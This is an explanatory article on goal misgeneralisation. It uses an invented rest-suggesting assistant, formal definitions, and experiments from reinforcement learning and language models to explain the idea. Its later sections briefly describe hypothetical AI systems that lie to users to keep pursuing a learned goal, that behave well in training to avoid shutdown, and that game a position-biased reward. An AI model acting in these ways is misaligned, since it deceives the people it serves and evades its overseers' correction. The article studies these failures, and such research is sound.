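# Goal misgeneralisation from narrow training contexts: the time-of-day habit and behaviour outside training

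## What is the time-of-day habit, and why does training not reveal it?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learning system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. It can arise when an incidental feature, such as the hour of the day or the layout of a question, accompanied the right behaviour throughout training. The system may then learn to respond to that feature.

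In an invented example, a company wants a conversational assistant to suggest rest to tired users and leave rested users alone, and trains it on 10,000 conversations. Tiredness shows in what people write (they mention having been awake for eighteen hours, or they lose track of the conversation), and the raters who score the assistant's replies never make a mistake. But most tired people are tired at night (from 22:00 until morning), so the conversations are spread very unevenly across the four combinations of tired or rested and night or day.

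| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Tired user | 4,900 | 100 |
| Rested user | 100 | 4,900 |

The rule the designers want, "suggest rest when the user is tired", gives the right behaviour in all 10,000 conversations. The rule "suggest rest after 22:00" uses only the time, and it gives the right behaviour in 9,800. It fails only for the 100 exhausted people who write in the daytime and get no suggestion, and the 100 wide-awake people who write at night and are told to rest. An assistant that has learned the second rule has the time-of-day habit.

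The *training distribution* is the mix of situations in the training cases and how often each occurs, here 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%. The *reward*, or more generally the feedback, is the score each reply receives, which the learning procedure uses to adjust the system. The *intended rule* is "suggest rest when the user is tired". A *proxy* is a rule that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere, here "suggest rest after 22:00". The *training context* is everything that accompanies the training cases without being part of the task, such as the hour. *Distinguishing cases* are those in which the two rules call for different behaviour, here 200 conversations.

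### Why the scores look good

Developers usually check a system with a held-out test, which scores the finished system on cases they set aside at random before training. Suppose the company holds out 1,000 further conversations from the same source. About 490 will be with tired users at night, 490 with rested users by day, and 10 in each of the other two groups. The clock rule gets 980 right, which is 98% again. A larger test from the same source would only measure the 98% more precisely. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a test of this sort supports a guarantee only about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

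In practice, a score of 98% probably would not reveal the habit. A system following the intended rule would score 100%, but real systems lose a couple of points for all sorts of reasons. For example, a second assistant might follow the intended rule but misread the user's state 2% of the time in every group. The two assistants compare as follows on the 10,000 training conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Clock rule right | Intended rule with 2% misreadings right |
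|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, night | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,802 |
| Rested, day | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,802 |
| Tired, day | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Rested, night | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The totals are identical, although one assistant has a minor weakness and the other has learned the wrong thing. Only their scores on the two small groups distinguish them. A stratified evaluation, as D'Amour and colleagues call it, splits a test set by some feature and compares the scores. It would work here, but someone would first have to suspect that the hour matters, and each small group contains about ten of the 1,000 conversations in the held-out test.

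The clock rule loses reward in those 200 training cases, so training slightly favours the intended rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) states a common heuristic for language models, that reward-based training selects whichever candidate behaviour earns the highest expected reward on the training tasks. By that heuristic the intended rule should win, by two percentage points. Whether such a small advantage is enough depends on how easily the learner picks up each rule. If the company had collected no distinguishing cases (5,000 tired users at night, 5,000 rested users by day), both rules would score 100% in training and on the held-out test, however many conversations the company gathered.

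Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated that purer case on a small scale by training a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test with the original arrangement could have told them apart.

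The same thing can happen to language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained several models on school mathematics problems with four possible answers, and always put the correct answer at option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% correctly, compared with 82% without the biased training and the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same reward, so a perfect proxy in the training data can lead a model to learn the wrong rule, but doesn't always.

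Making the labels more reliable does not help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained on labels that are always right to judge whether computer code is correct. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the human engineer would say about it. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, both policies are optimal there.

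### When the users change

Now the company offers the assistant to a different group of users, including many night-shift workers and people in time zones other than the one the assistant's clock is set to. Only 60% of these users fit the old pattern. Out of 10,000 conversations, 3,000 might be with tired users at night, 3,000 with rested users by day, 2,000 with tired users by day and 2,000 with rested users at night. The clock rule is right in 6,000 of these, or 60%, while the assistant that misreads 2% of cases is still right in 98%.

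The assistant with the habit behaves as it did before, so a lower score doesn't mean it has got worse. Its score is the share of users whose need matches the time of day. When that share is 98%, the score is 98%. Among people who all work nights and sleep by day, the score could be far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

These new conversations are *out of distribution*, which means that they come from conditions that differ from those that produced the training data. They can still be ordinary: a tired person wrote at two in the afternoon 100 times in training, and only the frequency has changed. In other cases, the new conditions include something that training never did. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She used to meet her friends in restaurants, so booking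 a restaurant had the same result as arranging what she preferred. When the pandemic starts and she prefers video calls, the assistant keeps booking tables. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training. Shah and colleagues point out that there are always many such features, which makes it hard to list in advance the ones that matter.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real medical case with the same structure. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital corresponds to the clock in the time-of-day habit. On scans from the familiar hospitals, the classifier appeared to be detecting pneumonia.

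In the example, users' messages show when they are tired. If they did not, the hour would be the best evidence available, and an assistant that relied on it would be making a sensible guess. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these two situations. In one, a system cannot get the best possible score on the training distribution without using the incidental feature. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks may have reflected information missing from the image itself. In the other, the intended kind of rule would score as well or better, but training produces a different rule because the scores barely differ. The time-of-day habit is of the second kind, because the text contained everything the assistant needed to judge tiredness.

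### Specification gaming, overfitting and the name of the error

In *specification gaming*, a system exploits a flaw in the reward or instructions it was given, though people often use the term for any unwanted behaviour by a trained system. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. The rest assistant would have a fault of this type if the company had rewarded it whenever a user ended the conversation soon after a suggestion to rest. It might then score very well by urging everybody to go to bed. An auditor of the training records would find the mistake, because bad replies would have high scores. In the time-of-day example, the same auditor could check all 10,000 scores and find each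 one correct.

Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is correct but compatible with more than one goal. This distinction depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, which would make 10,000 lopsided conversations a faulty specification. The narrower definition is more useful in practice, because a wrong reward needs correcting, whereas a correct reward on lopsided cases calls for different cases or some other source of information. It can still be hard to tell which error has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. They list it only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation, because the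 raters were told to put helpfulness first and may actually have preferred such answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two errors can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

*Overfitting* is a more familiar fault, and held-out tests exist largely to catch it. A system overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training cases that do not recur in new cases from the same source. In an extreme case, the assistant would memorise all 10,000 conversations and guess on anything unfamiliar. It would score 100% in training but about 50% on the held-out test, since half the users are tired, and the developers would notice at once. The clock rule passes this test because the link between night and tiredness does recur in new cases from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues use the word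 *shortcut* for rules like this, which work on held-out data but fail out of distribution.

An assistant that produced gibberish for users in another time zone would also score badly there, but that would be a *capability failure*, the loss of competent behaviour towards any goal. The assistant with the habit still converses fluently and words its suggestions kindly, so its error is called goal misgeneralisation instead. Some of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained also kept their competence, in that their written reasoning reached the right number before they chose option A anyway. In Qwen2.5-3B this happened on about 66% of test problems as judged by another language model, but on about 19% by a mechanical check of the final number, so its extent is uncertain. Whether a habit this simple counts as a goal is a matter of definition.

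*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes systems whose capabilities fail to carry over to new conditions from systems whose capabilities carry over but whose objective does not. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called the two properties "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed were the first experimental demonstrations of failures of objective robustness. A later version of their paper is titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah and colleagues also used the term "goal misgeneralisation" in 2022, and it has since become standard.

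## When does a learned habit count as a wrong goal?

The time-of-day habit fits some definitions of goal misgeneralisation better than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define the term for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. By their definition, a system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They call the training reward the *intended objective*, R, and the one the system appears to optimise the *behavioural objective*, R′. For the rest assistant, R rewards suggesting rest to tired users, and R′ rewards suggesting it after 22:00.

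To decide what a system "appears to optimise", an observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and compares two explanations of it. Under the agent explanation, the system is pursuing some reward, and the observer averages over the candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p_agent(τ | R) × η_agent(R)

Here η_agent(R) is how plausible the reward R was beforehand, p_agent(τ | R) is how probable the trajectory would be if the system were pursuing R, and Σ_R sums over all the candidate rewards. The device explanation has the same form but replaces the rewards with fixed policies, which map situations directly to actions. If p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average, the system counts as goal-directed. If its reward is also low, it has misgeneralised its goal.

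Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal square. One policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. They acknowledge that the method is hard to use beyond toy cases, because the prior plausibilities are hard to choose and the sums soon become too large to compute.

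The rest assistant would be a borderline case. In the grid, "it is heading for that square" predicts the move from every starting point, whereas a fixed policy has to specify a move for each square. The agent explanation has no such advantage over the clock rule, which is already simple. "It suggests rest after 22:00" predicts the same replies as "it is pursuing a reward for suggesting rest after 22:00", so the result would depend mostly on the priors.

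Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system. They treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They say a system misgeneralises its goal if its behaviour in new conditions fits a goal other than the intended one, although it still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They provisionally count a system as having a capability if a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly bring it out.

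That last condition can change whether a habit counts as a wrong goal. Two assistants might both base their suggestions on the time of day. One can usually tell whether a user is tired if asked directly, but doesn't use this ability when deciding what to suggest. The other never learned to recognise tiredness. Shah and colleagues would call the first case goal misgeneralisation and the second a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues do not require the system to be capable of the intended goal, so both assistants could qualify under their definition.

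### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the training problem and the resulting error separately. Its definitions are easiest to follow in the version of the example that has no distinguishing cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M∗ | The environment: its variables and how they affect one another | Users, their tiredness, their messages and the hour |
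| σ | One distribution of situations | Half tired at night, half rested by day |
| S | The set of training distributions | Only the distribution above |
| S̃ | A set of new distributions | For instance, half tired by day, half rested at night |
| π | A policy | Any rule for when to suggest rest |
| U | The training objective | 1 point if the reply suits the user's tiredness, otherwise 0 |
| Ũ | Some other objective | 1 point if the reply suits the hour, otherwise 0 |

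A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score. The environment M∗ with training distributions S has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if, for every σ in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The 10,000 one-sided conversations have this ambiguity. Any policy that suggests rest to the tired users at night and leaves the rested users alone by day gets the highest possible score under both U and Ũ, whatever it would do with a tired user at noon.

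Ambiguity is harmless if the two objectives never differ in any important way, so a further definition specifies when they do. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some distribution, inside or outside training, on which every policy that maximises Ũ has a much lower expected score on U than an optimal policy for U. In symbols, E_π[U] ≪ E_π∗[U], where E is the expected score, π is any policy that maximises Ũ, and π∗ is optimal for U. If every user is either tired by day or rested at night, the clock rule scores 0 and the intended rule scores 1. Among the night-shift workers and users in other time zones, the scores were 0.6 and 1. The definition sets no threshold for "much lower", so whether that second gap is large enough is a matter of judgement.

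An agent misgeneralises its goal on the new distributions S̃ if its policy is optimal for U on every distribution in S, and its policies on S̃ are optimal for Ũ but very poor by U. The first condition means that training succeeded, and the second rules out an agent that has stopped working.

The paper also proves that this can happen whenever training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, provided that the training procedure might produce any agent that is optimal on S. An agent that maximises U on the training distributions and Ũ everywhere else is optimal in training, so the procedure might produce it. The result doesn't show how likely this is, because real training procedures favour some optimal policies over others.

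Strictly speaking, these definitions exclude the original example, because the clock rule's 98% in training is not optimal. Real training rarely finds an exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, allow a shortfall ε from the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if α, the share of distinguishing cases in training, is no larger than ε, at least one policy that is good enough for training will pursue the proxy in deployment. In the example α is 0.02, so a company that would accept any assistant scoring 98% or more might end up with the clock rule.

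### Measuring the proxy return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show how to recognise the error from behaviour. In one of their experiments, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner of its maze during training. They then placed the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and calculated two scores. The true return was the reward it earned for reaching the cheese. The proxy return, which played no part in training, was the reward it would have earned if the goal had been to reach the corner. When mazes with the cheese elsewhere had been rare in training, a mouse trained by the standard method had a low true return and a high proxy return in the new mazes, which indicates a wrong goal. If both returns had been low, a capability failure would have been more likely, such as a mouse that could no longer find its way.

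For the rest assistant, suppose the company writes 200 new distinguishing conversations, 100 with tired users by day and 100 with rested users at night. A reply earns a true point if it does what the intended rule requires, a proxy point if it does what the clock rule requires, and no point if it is unintelligible. Five assistants might score as follows.

| Assistant | True return | Proxy return |
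|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended rule, misreads 2% of users | 196 | 4 |
| Follows the clock | 0 | 200 |
| Produces gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Always suggests rest | 100 | 100 |
| Decides by coin toss | About 100 | About 100 |

The rule about unintelligible replies is essential. The two rules disagree in all 200 conversations, so every intelligible reply earns exactly one of the two points. If gibberish counted as "no suggestion", the returns would always add up to 200 and no assistant could do badly on both. The last two rows also show why the company should look at each group separately. The assistant that always suggests rest earns all its true points from tired users, while the coin-tosser earns about half of its from each group.

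The test can only detect a proxy that somebody has thought of. If the mouse had learned to run expertly to the bottom right corner, both returns would usually be low and the test would suggest a capability failure. A high proxy return can also mislead, because any rule that agrees with the proxy on the test cases would produce it. If the company wrote all its night conversations for users in the dark and all its day conversations for users in daylight, an assistant that responded to darkness would look the same as one that responded to the clock.

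### Is "goal" the right word?

The main argument for calling a learned habit a goal is that it helps people predict what a system will do. The assistant's 60% score with its new users doesn't, on its own, show which of them it will fail. If people describe the assistant as aiming to suggest rest at night, they can predict which users will get a bad suggestion, and that the suggestion will be fluent and polite.

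Critics doubt that the published examples are cases of goal misgeneralisation. One commenter on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper by Shah and colleagues, argued that they looked like capability failures. In one example, the commenter wrote, the system naturally failed because the environment changed suddenly and it could not learn from the change. In another, a system rewarded for chopping down simulated trees nearly wiped them out but then learned to chop sustainably, which the commenter considered a success. In the last, a language model replied "What's 6?" when a user wanted it to add 6 and 2. The commenter attributed this to faulty pattern matching and thought it awkward to speak of a language model's goals.

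The first objection depends on what "capability" includes. The commenter included the ability to notice a change and adapt to it. Shah and colleagues mean the skills that the task requires, which a system can keep while using them badly. The point about the trees is weaker, since the system recovered only because the trees slowly grew back. When Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which trees could not return once they were all gone, the system destroyed them permanently.

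The objection about the language model is harder to answer. The model's prompt contained ten worked examples, and in each one the computer asked for two unknown values before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But we would expect the question "What's 6?" just as much if the model were copying the pattern of the examples, and the conversation gives no reason to prefer the explanation that it has a goal. The same is true of an assistant that does nothing more than suggest rest after 22:00.

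Purely behavioural definitions can also be too broad. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a mouse in a grid where nothing it does can get it any cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. Without some qualification, every system would count as pursuing everything beyond its influence. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system performs nearly optimally. They also left at least one candidate example out of their paper. Rohin Shah recalled in the comments that the team had tested whether a language model that summarised news articles would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but they excluded the example because the behaviour seemed merely strange. The term does exclude some failures, although the researchers had to judge where to draw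 the line.

### From a reflex to a goal

A more demanding standard is whether a system changes its methods to reach the same end. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar "goal loop" in AI systems that use tools. The system compares the current state with the intended one, acts to reduce the difference, and checks again.

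By this standard, the time-of-day habit is a reflex if the assistant simply adds a suggestion to its replies after 22:00, and a goal if the assistant acts to get users to rest at night, usually by making the suggestion. Either assistant would have a proxy return of 200 in the test above, because that test records only whether the suggestion appears.

An assistant with a reflex to suggest rest and one with the goal of getting users to rest would behave differently once the suggestion was unnecessary or failed. Suppose a user writes at 23:00 that she has turned off the lights and is about to go to sleep. The assistant with the reflex would still suggest rest, but the one with the goal would have no reason to. Another user replies that he works nights and has just got up. The assistant with the reflex might repeat the suggestion, while the one with the goal might try something else, such as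 reminding him of a morning appointment, making its answers duller, or claiming that the service is about to close.

Shah and colleagues imagine behaviour of this sort in the scheduling assistant that keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic. When the woman asks for a video call, it reminds her how much she has missed the restaurant's curry. She says she doesn't want to get ill, and it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID-19. Even from a real language model, a single rebuttal like this would be weak evidence of a goal, because the habit of arguing could have come from its training text. The evidence would be stronger if the system used methods absent from its training and switched between them according to which ones worked.

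Even then, the system need not contain an explicit goal or search through possible plans. *Mesa-optimisation* occurs when a trained model has itself learned to run an optimisation process. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### What follows for risk

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a capability failure, because a system pursuing a wrong goal can use all its abilities to bring about bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent system only causes accidents. Shah and colleagues studied a small-scale example, a simulated agent that had learned to follow a partner through a course. When they gave it a partner that took the wrong route, it scored much worse than it would have by moving at random.

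If the assistant's habit is only a reflex, the harm is fairly clearly limited to some tired people getting no suggestion and some rested people getting one they don't need. Giving the assistant access to email or a calendar would not make this worse, since the reflex doesn't use them. A reflex can still be dangerous if the action it triggers is dangerous. For example, a hospital system that reduced monitoring every night because patients had usually been stable at that hour could cause deaths without pursuing any goal.

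If the assistant flexibly pursued the goal of getting people to rest at night, every new tool would give it another way to do so, possibly including persuasion or deception. It could also be harder to correct. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that behaves well during training because it knows that its developers might otherwise shut it down and keep it from reaching its real goal. They also tell a longer story about a programming system that ends in catastrophe. They call that story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome. Evidence of a reflex gives little support to scenarios like these, because they require a system to foresee obstacles to its goal and change its behaviour accordingly.

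## Which experiments show trained systems pursuing a proxy?

The founding demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came from Langosco and colleagues, who published their experiments in 2021 and 2022, and from Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who added a more varied set in October 2022. Most of these systems were small neural networks that played simple computer games, where researchers could change one feature of the game and see how the system behaved.

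### CoinRun, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Their agents saw only pixels and learned by reinforcement learning, usually on 100,000 levels. With so many levels, an agent had to learn skills that would work in unseen levels, because it could not succeed by memorising a route.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

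Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so it seems to have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs, and their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. In both studies the agents mostly headed for the end of the level, but the results differ on whether they had learned anything about the coin. Agents trained with more varied coin positions missed the coin much less often in both studies.

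Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another version, the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and the mouse still relied on the cheese's usual location until that region was quite large. This version is closer to the time-of-day habit, since the clock rule was also right in most training cases but not all. In another maze task, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

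In *Keys and Chests*, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

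Unlike the coin's position, the keys were a necessary step towards the reward. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests. If a rest assistant had to ask how long users had been awake before deciding what to suggest, it might similarly keep asking people who had already told it.

### Two proxies in one agent

The agent's proxy in CoinRun might have been going right or reaching the wall at the end of the level, since both fit the results. To test which it was, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

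They also separately examined the agent's *actor*, which chooses moves, and its *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. During training, the critic's estimates help determine how the actor changes. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

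The critic had apparently learned to value being next to the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, so someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Correcting the critic might not be enough, because the actor can learn a proxy of its own.

### Following a partner

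Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received. In training, it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The partner disappeared at random moments, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

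The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere and never disappeared. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. That was a capability failure, whereas the agent with the bad partner still found its way around obstacles very well.

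The agent had never been rewarded for following anyone, but its training included the extra task of predicting the partner's location, which may have made following easier to learn. Shah and colleagues argue that the agent could in principle have detected the penalties and searched for the right order itself. Under their definition of a capability, the evidence that it could do this would be stronger if a little extra training made it do so.

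Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this failure arose unintentionally from their earlier work on how agents learn from one another.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

The experiment closest to the time-of-day habit is a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple earns 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, which loses 1 point per collision unless it has a shield. If it has one, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it has, up to ten.

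Shields earn no points themselves, but they are very useful while there are monsters. If a monster would otherwise hit the agent three times, a shield that destroys it saves 3 points, whereas an apple is worth only 1. Once all the monsters are gone, a shield saves nothing. The intended rule is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples afterwards. The proxy is to prefer shields even after the monsters are gone.

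The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then tested them all on 200-step games. Some monsters almost always survived the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest games hardly ever saw a grid without any. In longer games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept playing on a grid without them.

| Length of training games | Did training include grids without monsters? | Behaviour in games of 200 steps |
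|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Almost never | Collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps |
| 100 steps | Yes | Almost the same as the agents trained on 200 steps |
| 200 steps | Yes | Once the monsters were gone, picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random |

The agents trained on 25 steps still collected shields efficiently, but shields were no longer useful. In training, they had earned points for eating apples and never for collecting shields. But preferring shields almost always worked in the short games, so the agents had little reason to learn when to stop.

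The agents created the new conditions themselves by destroying the monsters, and the test gave them enough time to do so. The error therefore required no change to the game. A system can leave its training distribution just by running for longer than it did in training. Developers could easily miss this if they tested the system only on games of 25 steps.

The agents' error depended on timing, but they need not have learned anything about time, since their inputs included no clock or step counter. The short games mattered because they ended before the monsters were gone. The rest assistant could develop a similar error if the company trained it only on conversations between 22:00 and midnight, when nearly all users were tired. Suggesting rest to everyone would score well, and the assistant would keep doing it the next morning, so its mistakes would depend on the time of day even though it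 ignored the time.

An assistant like this would need a different test from one that had learned the clock rule. Both would fail with rested users at night, but only the one with the clock rule would also fail with tired users by day. A company that saw unwanted suggestions only at night could easily misdiagnose the problem.

The misgeneralisation was only partial. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum from following the intended rule to always preferring shields, and place the agents trained on 25 steps somewhere in the middle. For each length of game, they trained ten agents, left out the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 games each. The averages therefore describe typical agents well but may not reflect extreme ones.

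### Trees that stop growing back

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent's own success again changed its conditions. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down on a grid that started with ten. It never stopped learning, so there was no separate test. When n trees were left, the chance of a new one was

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance of a new tree appearing at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one left, and one in a million with none. The best strategy was therefore to stop chopping when trees were scarce.

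At first the agent was so clumsy that trees were rarely scarce, and every improvement in chopping earned it more reward. Both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fitted that experience. Once the agent became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the game it was playing, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer. Continued training can therefore correct a proxy, but in this case it did so only after the agent had cut down the trees.

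### Language models in 2022

The language model that produced the question "What's 6?" was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues did not train it further, so its only guide to the task was the ten worked examples in its prompt. Each used an expression with two unknown values, such as j + o − 6.

In tests on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked redundant questions, although its prompt told the computer to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher had clearly learned more than to ask exactly two questions, but it had not learned that it could ask none. It also sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

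The other language model, InstructGPT, is a weaker example. The researchers suspect that few of its training questions were harmful, so "give an informative answer" usually earned the same reward as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". GPT-3, which OpenAI developed into InstructGPT, responded to the same question about stealing from a grocery store with a list of other questions, whereas InstructGPT had learned to answer questions and answered this one competently.

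One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters had scored such answers well and others badly, so it remains unclear whether the feedback was correct. This uncertainty is likely to be common in systems trained on human ratings, because resolving it requires knowing how raters would have judged answers that the system never gave.

### Two hypothetical assistants

Shah and colleagues use a calculation to show how an assistant could learn a mistaken preference for night flights. A traveller dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. Her assistant watches her choose twice and looks for weights that explain her choices. It happens to settle on +1, −5 and +2. The first six flights below come from the paper, and the last two are an invented new choice.

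| Flight | Price | Stops | Time | True score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, taken | 7 | 0 | Night | −10 | 9 |
| First choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | Night | −12 | 1 |
| First choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | Day | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice, taken | 8 | 0 | Night | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice, rejected | 5 | 1 | Night | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice, rejected | 7 | 1 | Day | −12 | 2 |
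| New choice | 4 | 0 | Day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice | 9 | 0 | Night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flights she took. She chose those flights because they were non-stop, but they also left at night. When she can choose between two non-stop flights, the assistant books the more expensive one, which leaves at night. This assistant has no neural network and only searches for weights that fit her choices, so the problem isn't specific to deep learning.

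In the other hypothetical case, the assistant keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic. This failure is harder to prevent because the change is in the period rather than the time of day. The company in the rest example could look for tired users who write by day, since there were already 100 of them. The scheduling assistant would not have learned what to do during the pandemic from any number of social engagements before it.

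### Language models and robots since 2025

More recent studies have found similar errors in systems built on language models, although none described here repeats the 2022 games exactly. The closest match to CoinRun comes from robotics. *Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested such models by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. They had learned what to do in each scene and largely ignored the instruction.

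An ordinary test can fail to reveal that a model ignores its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained a robot model without showing it any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The test scenes were so similar to those in training that a robot could usually work out the task by looking. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model follows instructions, although the small gap does not prove that the second model ignored them.

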